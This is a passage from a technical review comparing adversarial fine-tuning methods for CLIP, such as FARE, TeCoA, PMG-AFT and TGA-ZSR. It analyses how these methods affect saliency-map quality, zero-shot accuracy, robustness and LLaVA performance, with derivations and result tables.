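Training against the worst perturbation therefore penalises the sum of the absolute slopes, which favours maps with a few large values over maps with many moderate ones. For an image with four input values, the gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have length 1, so a penalty on the squared length, like the one Mehrpanah and colleagues tested on classifiers, is the same for both. But their absolute values sum to 1 and 2, so an attacker who can change each value by up to 4/255 can move the score by about 0.016 in the first case and 0.031 in the second.

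The full method gives a slightly softer penalty. At the original weights, f already reproduces I_x on an unperturbed image. The error is zero there, and a squared error of zero has no slope, so the first-order argument would have nothing to work on. The noise fixes this by moving the score a little, by an amount ω. The quantity under penalty is then u = ω · g, where g is now the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image, and the largest value of u · δ − h(δ) is

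ε · Σ H(u_i), where H(u) = u²/(2η) if |u| ≤ η, and |u| − η/2 otherwise

For large values, this behaves like the absolute-value penalty. Near zero it is quadratic, so it doesn't drive small slopes all the way to zero.

The derivation is a good reason to expect sparser maps, but it doesn't guarantee them. The penalty also falls if all slopes shrink by the same factor, which leaves a normalised map unchanged. The argument also rests on a first-order approximation. Gong and colleagues prove that the worst perturbation under this approximation differs from the true one by a relative error of at most 5/(2μσ²), where μ = η/ε. In their settings, μ is 1/4 and σ is 1/255, so the limit is about 650,000. A limit on relative error is useful only if it is well below 1, so whether the maps improve has to be measured.

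### What TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE preserve

TeCoA trains on the labels. For a perturbed image z with label y, its loss is

−log( exp(cos_y) / Σ_k exp(cos_k) )

where cos_k is the cosine between the embedding of z and the text for class k. The sum covers only the classes of the training set. Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The loss takes no account of any other text, so training can distort the scores for classes outside the list. It also depends only on the direction of the embedding, and its length can drift, which matters to chat models that read CLIP's embeddings without rescaling them.

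PMG-AFT is the method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*. It keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two terms:

L = L_TeCoA + α · KL(P_adv ‖ P_orig) + β · KL(P_adv ‖ P_clean)

P_adv is the tuned model's class probabilities for the perturbed image, P_orig is the original CLIP's probabilities for the same perturbed image, and P_clean is the tuned model's probabilities for the unperturbed image. The first added term keeps the tuned model close to the original, and the second keeps its predictions steady under perturbation. Both terms still use probabilities computed over the training set's class texts.

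Wang and colleagues added the terms one at a time, using a ViT-B/32 tuned on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255. TeCoA alone reached a mean clean accuracy of 46.99%. Adding the comparison with the original CLIP raised this to 58.28%, close to the original's 59.98%. Adding the second term then lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points and raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points.

FARE, from Schlarmann and colleagues, drops the class texts altogether and trains on

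max over z of ‖f(z) − f_orig(x)‖², with every value of z within ε of x

This is nearly the formula that Gong and colleagues use, differing only in the noise and the quadratic part of h. If η is 0, h becomes a hard limit, like FARE's, and the penalty on the gradients becomes exactly ε times the sum of their absolute values. So the argument for sparser maps applies about as well to FARE, although its developers didn't design it for that and say they did not examine explainability.

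The table gives mean clean zero-shot accuracy in percent from three papers. The means cover 13 datasets in the first two rows and 16, including ImageNet, in the others.

| Source and setting | CLIP | TeCoA | PMG-AFT | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues: ViT-L/14, ImageNet, 2/255 | 73.1 | 60.0 | – | 67.0 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues: ViT-L/14, ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1 | 54.2 | – | 61.1 |
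| Wang and colleagues: ViT-B/32, Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 60.0 | 47.0 | 55.7 | – |
| *Diversifying Counterattacks*: Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 61.5 | 40.2 | 39.9 | 51.0 |
| *Diversifying Counterattacks*: Tiny ImageNet, 4/255 | 61.5 | 35.6 | 37.6 | 46.2 |

FARE lost much less accuracy than TeCoA in every comparison except on ImageNet itself. In the experiments of Schlarmann and colleagues at 2/255, TeCoA raised ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 80.2%, because it trains on the ImageNet labels, while FARE lowered it slightly, to 74.2%. Testing only on ImageNet would therefore favour TeCoA, despite its larger losses elsewhere.

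The evidence on PMG-AFT conflicts. It beat TeCoA by almost 9 points in the paper that introduced it, but *Diversifying Counterattacks* found them about equal at 1/255. That paper lists PMG-AFT at 12.87% on PCAM, a two-class dataset, both with and without an attack, which looks like a copying error. Replacing that score with 50% would raise the mean to about 42%, still far from 55.7%. The ImageNet scores differ just as widely, at 36.12% and 56.75%, and the published settings don't explain why.

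Smaller encoders seem to lose more accuracy. FARE at 4/255 lowered accuracy by 12.0 points for the ViT-L/14 and by 15.5 points (from 64.1% to 48.6%) for a ViT-B/32 on the same 13 datasets.

Some of the accuracy loss comes from fine-tuning itself. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on unperturbed Tiny ImageNet images, and its mean accuracy fell from 59.98% to 54.76%. PMG-AFT, which uses perturbed images, scored about one percentage point higher than this fine-tuned model.

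### When a label survives

FARE and Gong and colleagues' method are both designed to keep the embedding from moving. A short calculation gives how far it can move before the label changes.

Let v be an image's embedding before the change and v′ the embedding after it, both scaled to length 1, and suppose that ‖v′ − v‖ ≤ λ. The change may come from fine-tuning, from an attack, or from both. Let t_a and t_b be the embeddings of two class texts, also of length 1. The image gets label a rather than b if the gap between the scores, v · t_a − v · t_b = v · (t_a − t_b), is positive. This gap changes by

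|(v′ − v) · (t_a − t_b)| ≤ λ · ‖t_a − t_b‖

So label a is guaranteed to remain the prediction if, for every other class b, the original gap between a and b is larger than λ‖t_a − t_b‖. The distance between two text embeddings follows from their cosine similarity: ‖t_a − t_b‖ = √(2 − 2 cos(t_a, t_b)).

Suppose the text embeddings for "dog" and "car" have a cosine similarity of 0.80, and a photograph of a dog scores 0.03 higher with "dog". The text embeddings are 0.63 apart, so the label cannot change if the image embedding moves by less than 0.03 / 0.63 = 0.047, or about 2.7 degrees. For two breeds of terrier, the cosine similarity might be 0.95 and the score gap only 0.01. The text embeddings are then 0.32 apart, and the image embedding can move by up to 0.032 before the label can change. The score gap is two thirds smaller than in the first example, but this safe distance is only one third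 smaller, because the image embedding has to move further to change the gap by the same amount when the texts are similar.

Gong and colleagues state a simpler limit, that each score changes by at most λ. The gap between two scores could then change by up to 2λ, so this limit would guarantee the dog's label only up to a movement of 0.015. Schlarmann and colleagues prove a version for embeddings of any length, in which the cosine changes by at most 2/‖v‖ times the movement, so the limit is tighter for longer embeddings.

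The calculation helps explain why TeCoA does so much harm outside its training classes. Its loss depends only on the differences between those classes' scores, so an embedding can move in any direction that leaves these differences unchanged without raising the loss. Such a movement may still alter the difference between the scores of two types of aircraft. FARE's loss penalises movement in every direction.

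These limits describe the worst case. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so a movement in a random direction has only a small component along any particular t_a − t_b, and most labels should stay the same under much larger movements. Gong and colleagues don't report how far the embeddings moved, and their limit strictly applies only to embeddings averaged over noise. The calculation therefore can't predict a model's clean accuracy. It also doesn't cover image search, where two competing images can move in opposite directions.

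### What happened to the maps

Gong and colleagues tested localisation in a ViT-B/16 tuned at 4/255, using 12,419 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. The table gives the Point Game score, which is the percentage of maps whose highest value falls on the object, and the percentage of the map's total value that falls inside the outline.

| Explainer | Point Game, before / after tuning | Value inside the outline, before / after tuning |
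|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 25.77 / 71.15 | 31.32 / 53.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 51.00 / 73.98 | 43.71 / 63.76 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 86.61 / 87.40 | 60.54 / 62.77 |

Tuning greatly improves the simple gradient maps. Before tuning, they look like random noise and hardly vary with the text, but afterwards they follow the object the text names. Grad-CAM also improves a lot. Grad-ECLIP gains 0.8 points, or about 100 of 12,419 images.

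But the original CLIP with Grad-ECLIP scores 86.61%, well above the tuned model with either of the simpler explainers. For someone who only wants the map to highlight the right object, switching to Grad-ECLIP helps more than retraining the encoder and doesn't reduce accuracy. Tuning makes more sense for people who need plain gradients or want the encoder itself to depend on fewer parts of the image.

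The Grad-CAM baseline of 0.51 should be read with some caution, because Zhao and colleagues reported a Point Game score of only 0.18 for Grad-CAM on an untuned ViT-B/16. Their score for Grad-ECLIP, 0.89, is close to the one reported here. The two groups probably applied Grad-CAM differently or tested it on different images. Some of Grad-CAM's gain from tuning could disappear with another implementation.

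Grad-CAM's gain also almost disappeared in a second test, in which Gong and colleagues added a trained classification layer to the encoder and explained that layer's output. Simple gradients still improved, from 27.75% to 65.79%, but Grad-CAM rose only from 33.29% to 33.59%.

The outlined photographs come from the same dataset as the training images. To test whether the effect extends further, Gong and colleagues ran a remove-and-retrain test on birds (CUB-200) and general objects (Caltech-256) as well as on ImageNet classes. They deleted the pixels that a map ranked highest, trained new networks on the altered images, and measured how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell faster with the tuned CLIP's maps on all three datasets, which shows that the maps pick out pixels that carry information about the class. The test doesn't show that CLIP itself relied on those pixels, because it measures newly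 trained networks.

They also asked 20 people to guess an image's class from four unnamed Grad-CAM maps, one for each candidate class. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. For images the model had labelled correctly, people were right 73% of the time with the original CLIP's maps and 74% with the tuned model's. For images the model had labelled wrongly, the tuned model's maps raised this from 40% to 65%. Each of the four conditions had only five images, so the choice of images could account for some of the difference. People also tended to choose the sparsest map, which favours a method that makes maps sparse.

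Gong and colleagues measured stability in only one experiment, separate from the tests above. They added random noise to each picture and compared the Grad-CAM maps before and after. The table gives the structural similarity of the two maps, a standard measure of how alike two pictures are, where 100% means identical.

| Standard deviation of the noise | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 7/255 | 9/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
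| Original CLIP | 91.18% | 82.98% | 77.56% | 73.62% | 70.58% |
| Tuned CLIP | 99.99% | 99.96% | 99.79% | 99.37% | 98.55% |

After tuning, noise of this kind barely changed the Grad-CAM maps. Random noise is a mild test, though, because it changes each colour value without regard to the map, so most of its effects cancel, whereas an attack searches for the combination of changes that moves the map most. The measure may also favour the tuned model, because two maps that are blank over most of the image match almost everywhere, even if their few bright spots differ. A much harder test would be to attack the tuned model's map and score the overlap of the highest-ranked patches, but the paper does not include one.

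### What happened to classification accuracy

For the accuracy tests, Gong and colleagues switched to the larger ViT-L/14 to compare their results with FARE's. They tuned it on ImageNet with three budgets. All figures are clean accuracies in percent, and the row for the other 12 datasets is calculated from the published scores.

| Test set | Original CLIP | Tuned at 1/255 | Tuned at 2/255 | Tuned at 4/255 |
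|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.90 | 75.92 | 74.60 | 70.88 |
| Mean of 13 zero-shot datasets | 72.95 | 70.11 | 67.06 | 60.99 |
| EuroSAT | 62.65 | 31.61 | 24.74 | 18.56 |
| Mean of the other 12 | 73.80 | 73.32 | 70.59 | 64.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.08 | 75.34 | 69.66 | 57.31 |
| Flowers | 79.17 | 75.74 | 70.34 | 57.64 |
| Caltech-101 | 83.30 | 84.47 | 85.03 | 84.73 |

The published mean for 4/255 is slightly wrong, because the 13 scores average 61.22. The loss at that budget is about 12 points with either mean.

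At 1/255 the mean accuracy fell by only 2.8 points. On EuroSAT, where the model must sort satellite pictures by land use, accuracy fell by half, or 31.04 points, which accounts for 2.4 points of the drop in the mean (31.04 / 13). The other 12 datasets lost half a point on average, and on CIFAR-100 the tuned model did better than the original. Tuning at 1/255 therefore has very little effect on accuracy for everyday photographs.

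At 4/255, accuracy fell on a wide range of datasets. Even without EuroSAT, the average loss across the other 12 was 9 points, and the loss on Flowers was more than 21. Accuracy did not fall on Caltech-101, whose pictures show single objects much as ImageNet's do. The mean slightly understates the loss for every version of the model because it includes PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images. The original CLIP scored 52% on PCAM, close to chance, so its accuracy there had little room to fall.

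Accuracy on EuroSAT also collapses with other methods. FARE at 1/255 gave 31.35%, almost the same figure. Wang and colleagues found that EuroSAT accuracy fell from 50.84% to 38.60% after fine-tuning on ordinary Tiny ImageNet pictures, and to 18.88% with TeCoA. Fine-tuning on photographs of objects seems to erase some of what CLIP has learned about satellite images even without perturbations, and the perturbations make this worse.

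This method and FARE have nearly identical accuracies, as one would expect from such similar training formulas. Gong and colleagues report means of 70.11% and 70.10% at 1/255, and 67.06% and 67.04% at 2/255. The extra terms meant to clean up the maps therefore cause no loss of accuracy beyond FARE's.

Although fine-tuning causes this loss, it also makes the labels harder to attack. With perturbations of up to 4/255, mean accuracy was 0% for the original CLIP, 7.1% for the model tuned at 1/255, 21.5% for the model tuned at 2/255 and 33.1% for the model tuned at 4/255.

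### Gains and costs on the same backbone

The large improvements in the maps, including the 45-point gain in localisation, were measured on a ViT-B/16. The accuracy figures, including the 12-point loss, come from a ViT-L/14, so the gain and the loss can't be treated as a trade-off within one model. FARE's larger losses on a ViT-B/32 suggest that the ViT-B/16 may have lost more than 12 points.

The gains may also be smaller on the larger model. In a separate comparison with FARE, Gong and colleagues report a Point Game score for simple gradients of 33.19% with their method and 30.06% with FARE, both less than half of the 71.15% in the main test. They don't name the encoder, but the lower scores are probably due to ViT-L/14, since the comparison includes results for LLaVA, a chat model that uses it. For Grad-CAM, the scores were 74.31% with their method and 70.05% with FARE. The map-specific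 terms therefore seem to add 3 or 4 points to what FARE achieves by itself.

One experiment reports both localisation and accuracy for the same models. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14 on MS-COCO photographs in two ways. The usual method used only the images and stabilised the whole embedding. The other also used the captions and stabilised the score for each image's own caption instead. All figures are in percent.

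| Measure | Images only | With captions |
|---|---|---|
| Point Game, simple gradients | 28.88 | 49.10 |
| Point Game, Grad-CAM | 60.41 | 58.02 |
| Point Game, Grad-ECLIP | 86.44 | 87.55 |
| Mean clean accuracy, 13 datasets | 57.54 | 48.89 |
| ImageNet clean accuracy | 56.76 | 45.58 |

Using the captions improved simple gradients by 20 points but lowered zero-shot accuracy by almost 9 points. It made little difference to the other two explainers. The calculation about labels suggests why accuracy fell. Training with captions limits the embedding's movement only along the direction of one text, so the embedding can still move in directions that matter to other texts. The mean accuracy in the table is 15 points lower than the untouched ViT-L/14's without captions and 24 points lower with them. The experiment has no localisation scores for the untouched ViT-L/14, so we can't tell how much either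 version improved the maps.

The most attractive setting is a budget of 1/255, which lowers accuracy only slightly outside EuroSAT and, Gong and colleagues argue, still improves the maps greatly. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, in which the simple-gradient maps look much cleaner at 1/255 than in the original CLIP and become more concise as the budget grows. They give no localisation or stability scores for 1/255. They also don't measure Recall@K for any of their models, so the effect of this tuning on retrieval is unknown.

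In the same paper, Gong and colleagues measured how closely the responses of individual units in the encoder match a single nameable concept, such as "cat". The match improved as the budget rose to 4/255 and then stopped improving, so a larger budget would probably lower accuracy further for little benefit.

### Effects on LLaVA

LLaVA passes CLIP's image features to a language model, which writes an answer. Its developers trained it with the original CLIP, but FARE and the method of Gong and colleagues keep the embeddings close to the original ones, so a user can swap in the tuned encoder without retraining the rest.

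Gong and colleagues did this and combined the language model's attention with the image encoder's to get a map for each word of the answer. With the tuned encoder, the maps look sparser and highlight the objects that the words name. LLaVA once described a cat that wasn't there, and the map for "cat" highlighted a black bag, which explained the mistake.

The measured gains are small. On 144 images, the Point Game score rose from 5.56% (8 images) to 7.64% (11 images). FARE's encoder also scored 5.56%. Other measures moved in the same direction, and the share of the map inside the object's outline rose from 19.71% to 21.82%. Both before and after tuning, the hottest point fell outside the object in more than 90% of images. Gong and colleagues attribute this to a known fault of vision transformers, in which a few background patches take on extreme values. Tuning does not fully correct this fault.

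They also write that the tuned encoder does not make LLaVA's sentences worse, and support this with a few example answers. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the effect for FARE on much larger sets of clean images. In the table below, CIDEr scores a caption by comparing it with several written by people, and the hallucination score is an F1 score for questions about whether an object is in the picture. Higher is better in every column.

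| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO captions (CIDEr) | Answers to questions (VQAv2, %) | Hallucination test (POPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 71.7 | 80.8 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 68.3 | 76.3 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 66.9 | 75.9 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 63.2 | 72.2 |

LLaVA got worse at all three tasks with every tuned encoder, and the drop was much larger with TeCoA. Gong and colleagues' method gives almost the same classification accuracy as FARE at each budget, so LLaVA's answers would probably get worse by a similar amount with it. A loss of this size could easily fail to show up in a few well-chosen examples.

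### Would more varied training images reduce the cost?

Gong and colleagues think that the loss of accuracy depends partly on the training images. At 4/255, the model lost 4 points on ImageNet, which it was trained on, and about 12 on the other datasets. They argue that if tuning protects accuracy on images that resemble the training images, then training on more diverse images should protect more of it. Adding satellite pictures or scans would be easy because the method doesn't need labels or captions. But they used one dataset at a time, and they say they did not investigate the effect of the amount and diversity of data.

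In the paper's MS-COCO experiment, the ViT-L/14 tuned on images without captions had a mean accuracy of 57.54%, against about 61% for the one tuned on ImageNet. The difference was much larger on ImageNet's test images, 56.76% against 70.88%. So the choice of images matters, and the model keeps most of its accuracy on the kind of picture it saw during tuning. These results hint that diversity matters but don't isolate its effect, because MS-COCO is much smaller and two passes over it would also mean far fewer training steps.

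The ImageNet comparison also has a weakness. Caltech-101 wasn't in the training data either, yet it lost no accuracy at 4/255, while CIFAR-100, which also shows everyday objects, lost almost 14 points. CIFAR's images are only 32 pixels wide and become blurry when enlarged for CLIP. Fine-tuning on sharp photographs may not preserve accuracy on blurry images, whatever they show, so training data might need to vary in image quality as well as subject.

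## Training that keeps attention or attribution maps the same under attack

Gong and colleagues got clearer maps as a by-product of holding CLIP's embedding steady. TGA-ZSR, Comp-TGA and CBA-FAPT instead use a training loss that penalises differences between the map for a clean image and the map for an attacked copy. Their developers steadied the maps to keep labels correct under attack, so the papers report clean and robust accuracy in detail but contain very little evidence about how stable the maps became.

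### How TGA-ZSR uses the map

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, noticed that attacks aimed at CLIP's predicted label often change its attention map too. In several of their examples, the map highlights an animal's head in the clean photograph but something else in the attacked copy.

Despite its name, "text-guided attention" does not use attention weights. It is a patch-text similarity map:

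A(x) = f_g(x) · g(t)ᵀ

Here f_g(x) contains one embedding per patch of the image x, and g(t) is the embedding of the text t. The method enlarges the resulting grid of values to the image's size and normalises it. During training, t is the prompt for the image's correct class, so the method needs labelled images.

Training uses a frozen copy of the original CLIP and a second copy whose image encoder changes. For an image x and its attacked version x_a, the loss is

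L = L_CE + α · ‖A_tuned(x_a) − A_orig(x)‖ + β · ‖A_tuned(x) − A_orig(x)‖

L_CE is a classification loss on the attacked image, much like TeCoA's. The α term, called attention refinement, pulls the attacked image's map towards the map that the original CLIP gives the clean image. The β term, called the model constraint, uses only clean images and keeps the tuned model's maps for them close to the original model's.

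Suppose an image has four patches and the original CLIP's clean map is (0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). If the tuned model's map for the attacked image is (0.4, 0.3, 0.7, 0.1), the refinement distance is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71. If its map for the clean image is (0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1), the constraint distance is 0.14. By the triangle inequality, the attack can move the tuned model's map by at most the sum of these distances, 0.85. Here it moves the map by 0.57. Making both distances small therefore makes the map stable, at least on the images and attacks used in training.

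But TGA-ZSR trains on the perturbations that most increase the classification loss, whereas RAR, the penalty for classifiers, searches for the perturbation that changes the map most. An attacker who wants to change the map without changing the label might therefore use perturbations that never occur in TGA-ZSR's training. TGA-ZSR's training loss also covers only the map for the correct class, not the maps for other texts a user might enter.

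### Comp-TGA adds a prompt for the background

The original map sometimes highlights irrelevant regions even on clean images, and TGA-ZSR then trains the model to reproduce a poor map. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, try to correct this with a second prompt, "This is not a photo of a [class]". They compute a map A_non for it, which should highlight the background, and combine the two maps patch by patch:

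A_comp = A × (1 − A_non)

If a patch on the dog has A = 0.9 and A_non = 0.3, its combined value is 0.63. A background patch with A = 0.6 and A_non = 0.8 gets 0.12. The dog patch scores 1.5 times as high as the background patch before combining and about five times as high after. Comp-TGA then uses the same loss as TGA-ZSR, with A_comp in place of A.

This depends on CLIP giving different maps for two sentences that differ by one word. If the two maps were identical, the formula would become A × (1 − A), which is highest at A = 0.5 and would lower the values of the patches that match best. In the example pictures, the second prompt does highlight backgrounds. On the original CLIP, the combined map also overlaps better with hand-drawn object outlines, scoring 0.363 against 0.310 on 50 ImageNet classes.

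### Clean and robust accuracy on 16 datasets

Both papers tune a CLIP ViT-B/32 on Tiny ImageNet using a two-step attack and test it with a 100-step attack, each at a budget of 1/255. The weights α and β are 0.08 and 0.05 for TGA-ZSR and 0.10 each for Comp-TGA. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

| Test set | CLIP | TeCoA | PMG-AFT | FARE | TGA-ZSR | Comp-TGA |
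|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.3 / 0.9 | 64.0 / 37.6 | 67.1 / 47.1 | 77.5 / 23.9 | 75.7 / 64.0 | 76.1 / 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.1 / 2.4 | 66.1 / 30.3 | 74.6 / 46.0 | 87.6 / 21.3 | 86.5 / 61.5 | 84.5 / 70.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.5 / 0.3 | 36.7 / 17.5 | 44.7 / 25.8 | 62.8 / 10.7 | 56.5 / 35.3 | 55.6 / 42.3 |
| STL-10 | 97.0 / 26.1 | 87.2 / 67.2 | 88.9 / 74.5 | 94.3 / 59.6 | 93.5 / 84.2 | 92.9 / 86.2 |
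| SUN397 (scenes) | 57.3 / 1.0 | 40.5 / 19.7 | 37.4 / 22.2 | 49.9 / 8.3 | 52.0 / 33.2 | 51.5 / 34.6 |
| Food101 | 83.9 / 6.6 | 35.1 / 14.8 | 37.5 / 19.6 | 70.0 / 11.0 | 57.6 / 34.0 | 54.0 / 33.6 |
| Pets | 87.4 / 3.8 | 66.2 / 36.4 | 66.3 / 41.6 | 81.5 / 24.6 | 77.3 / 57.8 | 76.5 / 60.1 |
| Flowers | 65.5 / 1.2 | 38.8 / 22.5 | 35.7 / 23.5 | 57.1 / 15.5 | 48.1 / 34.6 | 46.1 / 35.8 |
| DTD (textures) | 40.7 / 2.0 | 25.5 / 17.5 | 21.2 / 15.1 | 36.3 / 11.0 | 29.1 / 22.1 | 29.4 / 23.9 |
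| EuroSAT | 42.6 / 0.1 | 17.1 / 12.1 | 17.8 / 12.5 | 22.7 / 0.1 | 24.2 / 14.3 | 23.3 / 16.6 |
| Aircraft | 20.3 / 0.0 | 6.8 / 1.6 | 4.7 / 2.0 | 14.2 / 0.8 | 11.9 / 4.8 | 11.3 / 5.4 |
| ImageNet | 59.2 / 1.2 | 37.1 / 18.2 | 35.9 / 21.4 | 51.8 / 10.5 | 48.0 / 28.7 | 46.1 / 29.5 |
| Caltech-101 | 85.3 / 19.9 | 74.6 / 55.9 | 76.7 / 62.4 | 84.0 / 46.0 | 80.7 / 71.0 | 80.5 / 72.2 |
| Caltech-256 | 81.7 / 12.6 | 62.5 / 41.9 | 62.0 / 46.0 | 77.5 / 34.4 | 74.7 / 60.1 | 73.3 / 60.8 |
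| Cars | 52.0 / 0.2 | 24.7 / 8.5 | 25.2 / 11.7 | 44.4 / 4.4 | 36.6 / 20.4 | 36.6 / 22.2 |
| PCAM | 52.1 / 0.1 | 50.0 / 47.4 | 50.0 / 48.6 | 46.1 / 10.2 | 49.6 / 47.8 | 49.5 / 48.6 |
| Mean | 64.4 / 4.9 | 45.8 / 28.1 | 46.6 / 32.5 | 59.9 / 18.3 | 56.4 / 42.1 | 55.4 / 44.5 |

The abstract of the 2026 paper reports robust accuracy 9.58 points higher than PMG-AFT's for TGA-ZSR and 11.95 points higher for Comp-TGA. Clean accuracy is also higher than PMG-AFT's, by 9.8 points for TGA-ZSR and 8.8 for Comp-TGA, but it is 8.0 and 9.0 points lower than the original CLIP's, whereas FARE loses only 4.6 points.

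The means understate these losses because they include Tiny ImageNet, the training dataset, on which TGA-ZSR gained 18 points. On the other 15 datasets, TGA-ZSR lost 9.8 points on average, Comp-TGA 10.8 and FARE 6.2. TGA-ZSR lost 26 points on Food101, 18 on EuroSAT and 17 on Flowers. In a separate test on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, TGA-ZSR's accuracy fell from 29.5% to 13.8%.

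TGA-ZSR's advantage over PMG-AFT also depends on which PMG-AFT results one uses. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, with the same encoder, training data and budget, PMG-AFT lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy, less than TGA-ZSR did.

The results depended heavily on the training data. When Yu and colleagues trained on 100 ImageNet classes instead, TGA-ZSR's mean clean accuracy was 46.9%, a loss of 17.5 points. Its lead over PMG-AFT shrank to 3.8 points in clean accuracy and 0.8 in robust accuracy. FARE's clean accuracy was higher, at 60.0%.

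TGA-ZSR kept much more of its clean accuracy when trained on Tiny ImageNet at a tenth of the usual learning rate. It reached 61.3% clean accuracy and 24.4% robust accuracy, both higher than FARE's figures in the table. This is the most attractive result in the 2024 paper for someone who cares mainly about clean accuracy, but the paper includes no measurement of the maps at this rate.

Training time is moderate. In the 2026 comparison, one training batch took 0.96 seconds with TGA-ZSR and 1.10 with Comp-TGA, against 0.25 with FARE, 0.65 with TeCoA and 1.06 with PMG-AFT. Full training took three to four hours on an RTX 3090 graphics card. None of these methods slows the model down after training.

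### Stronger attacks remove most of the robust gain

The robust accuracies in the table are doubtful. Each step of the test attack is as large as the whole budget, so the attack can't make fine adjustments. The original CLIP kept 26% accuracy on STL-10 under this attack, but only 0.03% under AutoAttack, a stronger standard combination of attacks.

Under AutoAttack, TGA-ZSR and PMG-AFT had the same mean robust accuracy, 30.8%, and Comp-TGA reached 31.4%. The 2024 paper acknowledges that the improvement under AutoAttack is limited. These figures also come from different versions of the models. For AutoAttack, Yu and colleagues lowered β from 0.05 to 0.009 for TGA-ZSR and from 0.10 to 0.07 for Comp-TGA. The retuned models have lower clean accuracy:

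| Model | Clean accuracy | Original attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT | 46.6% | 32.5% | 30.8% |
| TGA-ZSR, β = 0.05 | 56.4% | 42.1% | not reported |
| TGA-ZSR, β = 0.009 | 50.4% | not reported | 30.8% |
| Comp-TGA, β = 0.10 | 55.4% | 44.5% | not reported |
| Comp-TGA, β = 0.07 | 48.9% | not reported | 31.4% |

Neither paper shows that a single TGA-ZSR model has both 56% clean accuracy and high robust accuracy under a strong attack. The retuned version still has 3.8 points more clean accuracy than PMG-AFT at the same robust accuracy. This is a useful improvement, but much smaller than the one in the headline figures.

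The results are also very sensitive to the weights. Raising α from 0.08 to 0.09 lowered TGA-ZSR's robust accuracy from 42.0% to 32.3%, while clean accuracy fell by less than two points. Increasing the test budget from 1/255 to 2/255 lowered robust accuracy from 42.1% to 11.5%, well below PMG-AFT's 19.6%. A plausible explanation for both results is that the attack misses perturbations that exist at certain weights. Running AutoAttack on the main models would settle this.

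### Which term protects clean accuracy

The 2026 paper trains both methods with different values of α and β, including zero. This separates the effects of two terms, one that steadies the map under attack and one that keeps the model close to the original CLIP. The published grid doesn't label its axes clearly, but only one reading of them agrees with the separate component tests. In the table, each term is either absent or has a weight of 0.1.

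| Terms added to the classification loss | TGA-ZSR, clean / robust | Comp-TGA, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 / 29.45 | 44.97 / 29.45 |
| Refinement only | 50.42 / 31.44 | 46.16 / 30.36 |
| Constraint only | 58.98 / 26.72 | 55.19 / 42.69 |
| Both | 56.26 / 31.10 | 55.44 / 44.46 |

The constraint to the original model accounts for most of the protection of clean accuracy. Alone, it raised clean accuracy by 14.0 points in TGA-ZSR and 10.2 in Comp-TGA, while refinement alone raised it by 5.5 and 1.2. Adding refinement to the constraint lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points in TGA-ZSR and raised it by 0.3 in Comp-TGA.

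Even the 5.5 points from refinement may not come from stability. The refinement term compares the attacked image's map with the original CLIP's map, so it also keeps the tuned model close to the original. Neither paper tests a term that compares the tuned model's map for the attacked image with its own map for the clean image, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

Other ways of keeping the model close to the original also preserve accuracy. FARE lost less clean accuracy than either method here. In Wang and colleagues' tests, comparing the model with the original CLIP during training, as PMG-AFT does, also raised clean accuracy. Keeping the model close to the original appears to matter more than using a saliency map to do it.

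Comp-TGA's constraint term raised robust accuracy by 13 points, which is harder to explain because the term involves no attacked images. Better clean accuracy could account for some of the gain, since a model has to classify an image correctly before it can resist an attack on it. But the same kind of term raised TGA-ZSR's clean accuracy even more and lowered its robust accuracy. The gain may be another sign that the test attack is weak.

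Yu and colleagues also replaced the text-guided map with Grad-CAM. Clean accuracy was 45.02% and robust accuracy 29.47%, which they describe as comparable to PMG-AFT. Training with no map term gave almost exactly the same result, so the Grad-CAM terms had practically no effect. Keeping the text-guided map but measuring differences with a cosine or absolute distance also had practically no effect, with clean accuracy at about 45.0% in both cases.

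These tests don't show that text-guided maps or the ordinary L2 distance are better in principle, because the paper reports no separate tuning of the penalty weight for the alternatives. The size of a penalty depends on the scale of the distance as well as on its weight. If two maps of 224 by 224 values differ by 0.1 everywhere, the L2 distance between them is 22.4, whereas a cosine distance can't exceed 2. A weight that suits the L2 distance could therefore make a cosine penalty negligible.

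### CBA-FAPT tunes prompts and leaves the encoders frozen

*Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compares a model's maps for clean and attacked images without using the original CLIP as a reference. Its method, CBA-FAPT, also changes far fewer parameters.

Prompt tuning keeps the weights of both encoders fixed and trains only a few extra vectors, called prompts, which enter the encoders alongside the image patches and words. CBA-FAPT uses two prompt vectors in each of the first nine layers of both encoders, and derives the text prompts from the image prompts through a learned projection. Removing the prompts restores the original CLIP exactly, while undoing ordinary fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old weights. With the prompts in place, both the image and text embeddings change, whereas TGA-ZSR changes only the image embeddings.

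The map combines the same quantities as Grad-ECLIP: a forward part λ_i, the similarity between the class token and patch i; a backward part w_c, the gradient of the match score; and the patch's values v_ic. Unlike Grad-ECLIP, it has no ReLU and so keeps negative values:

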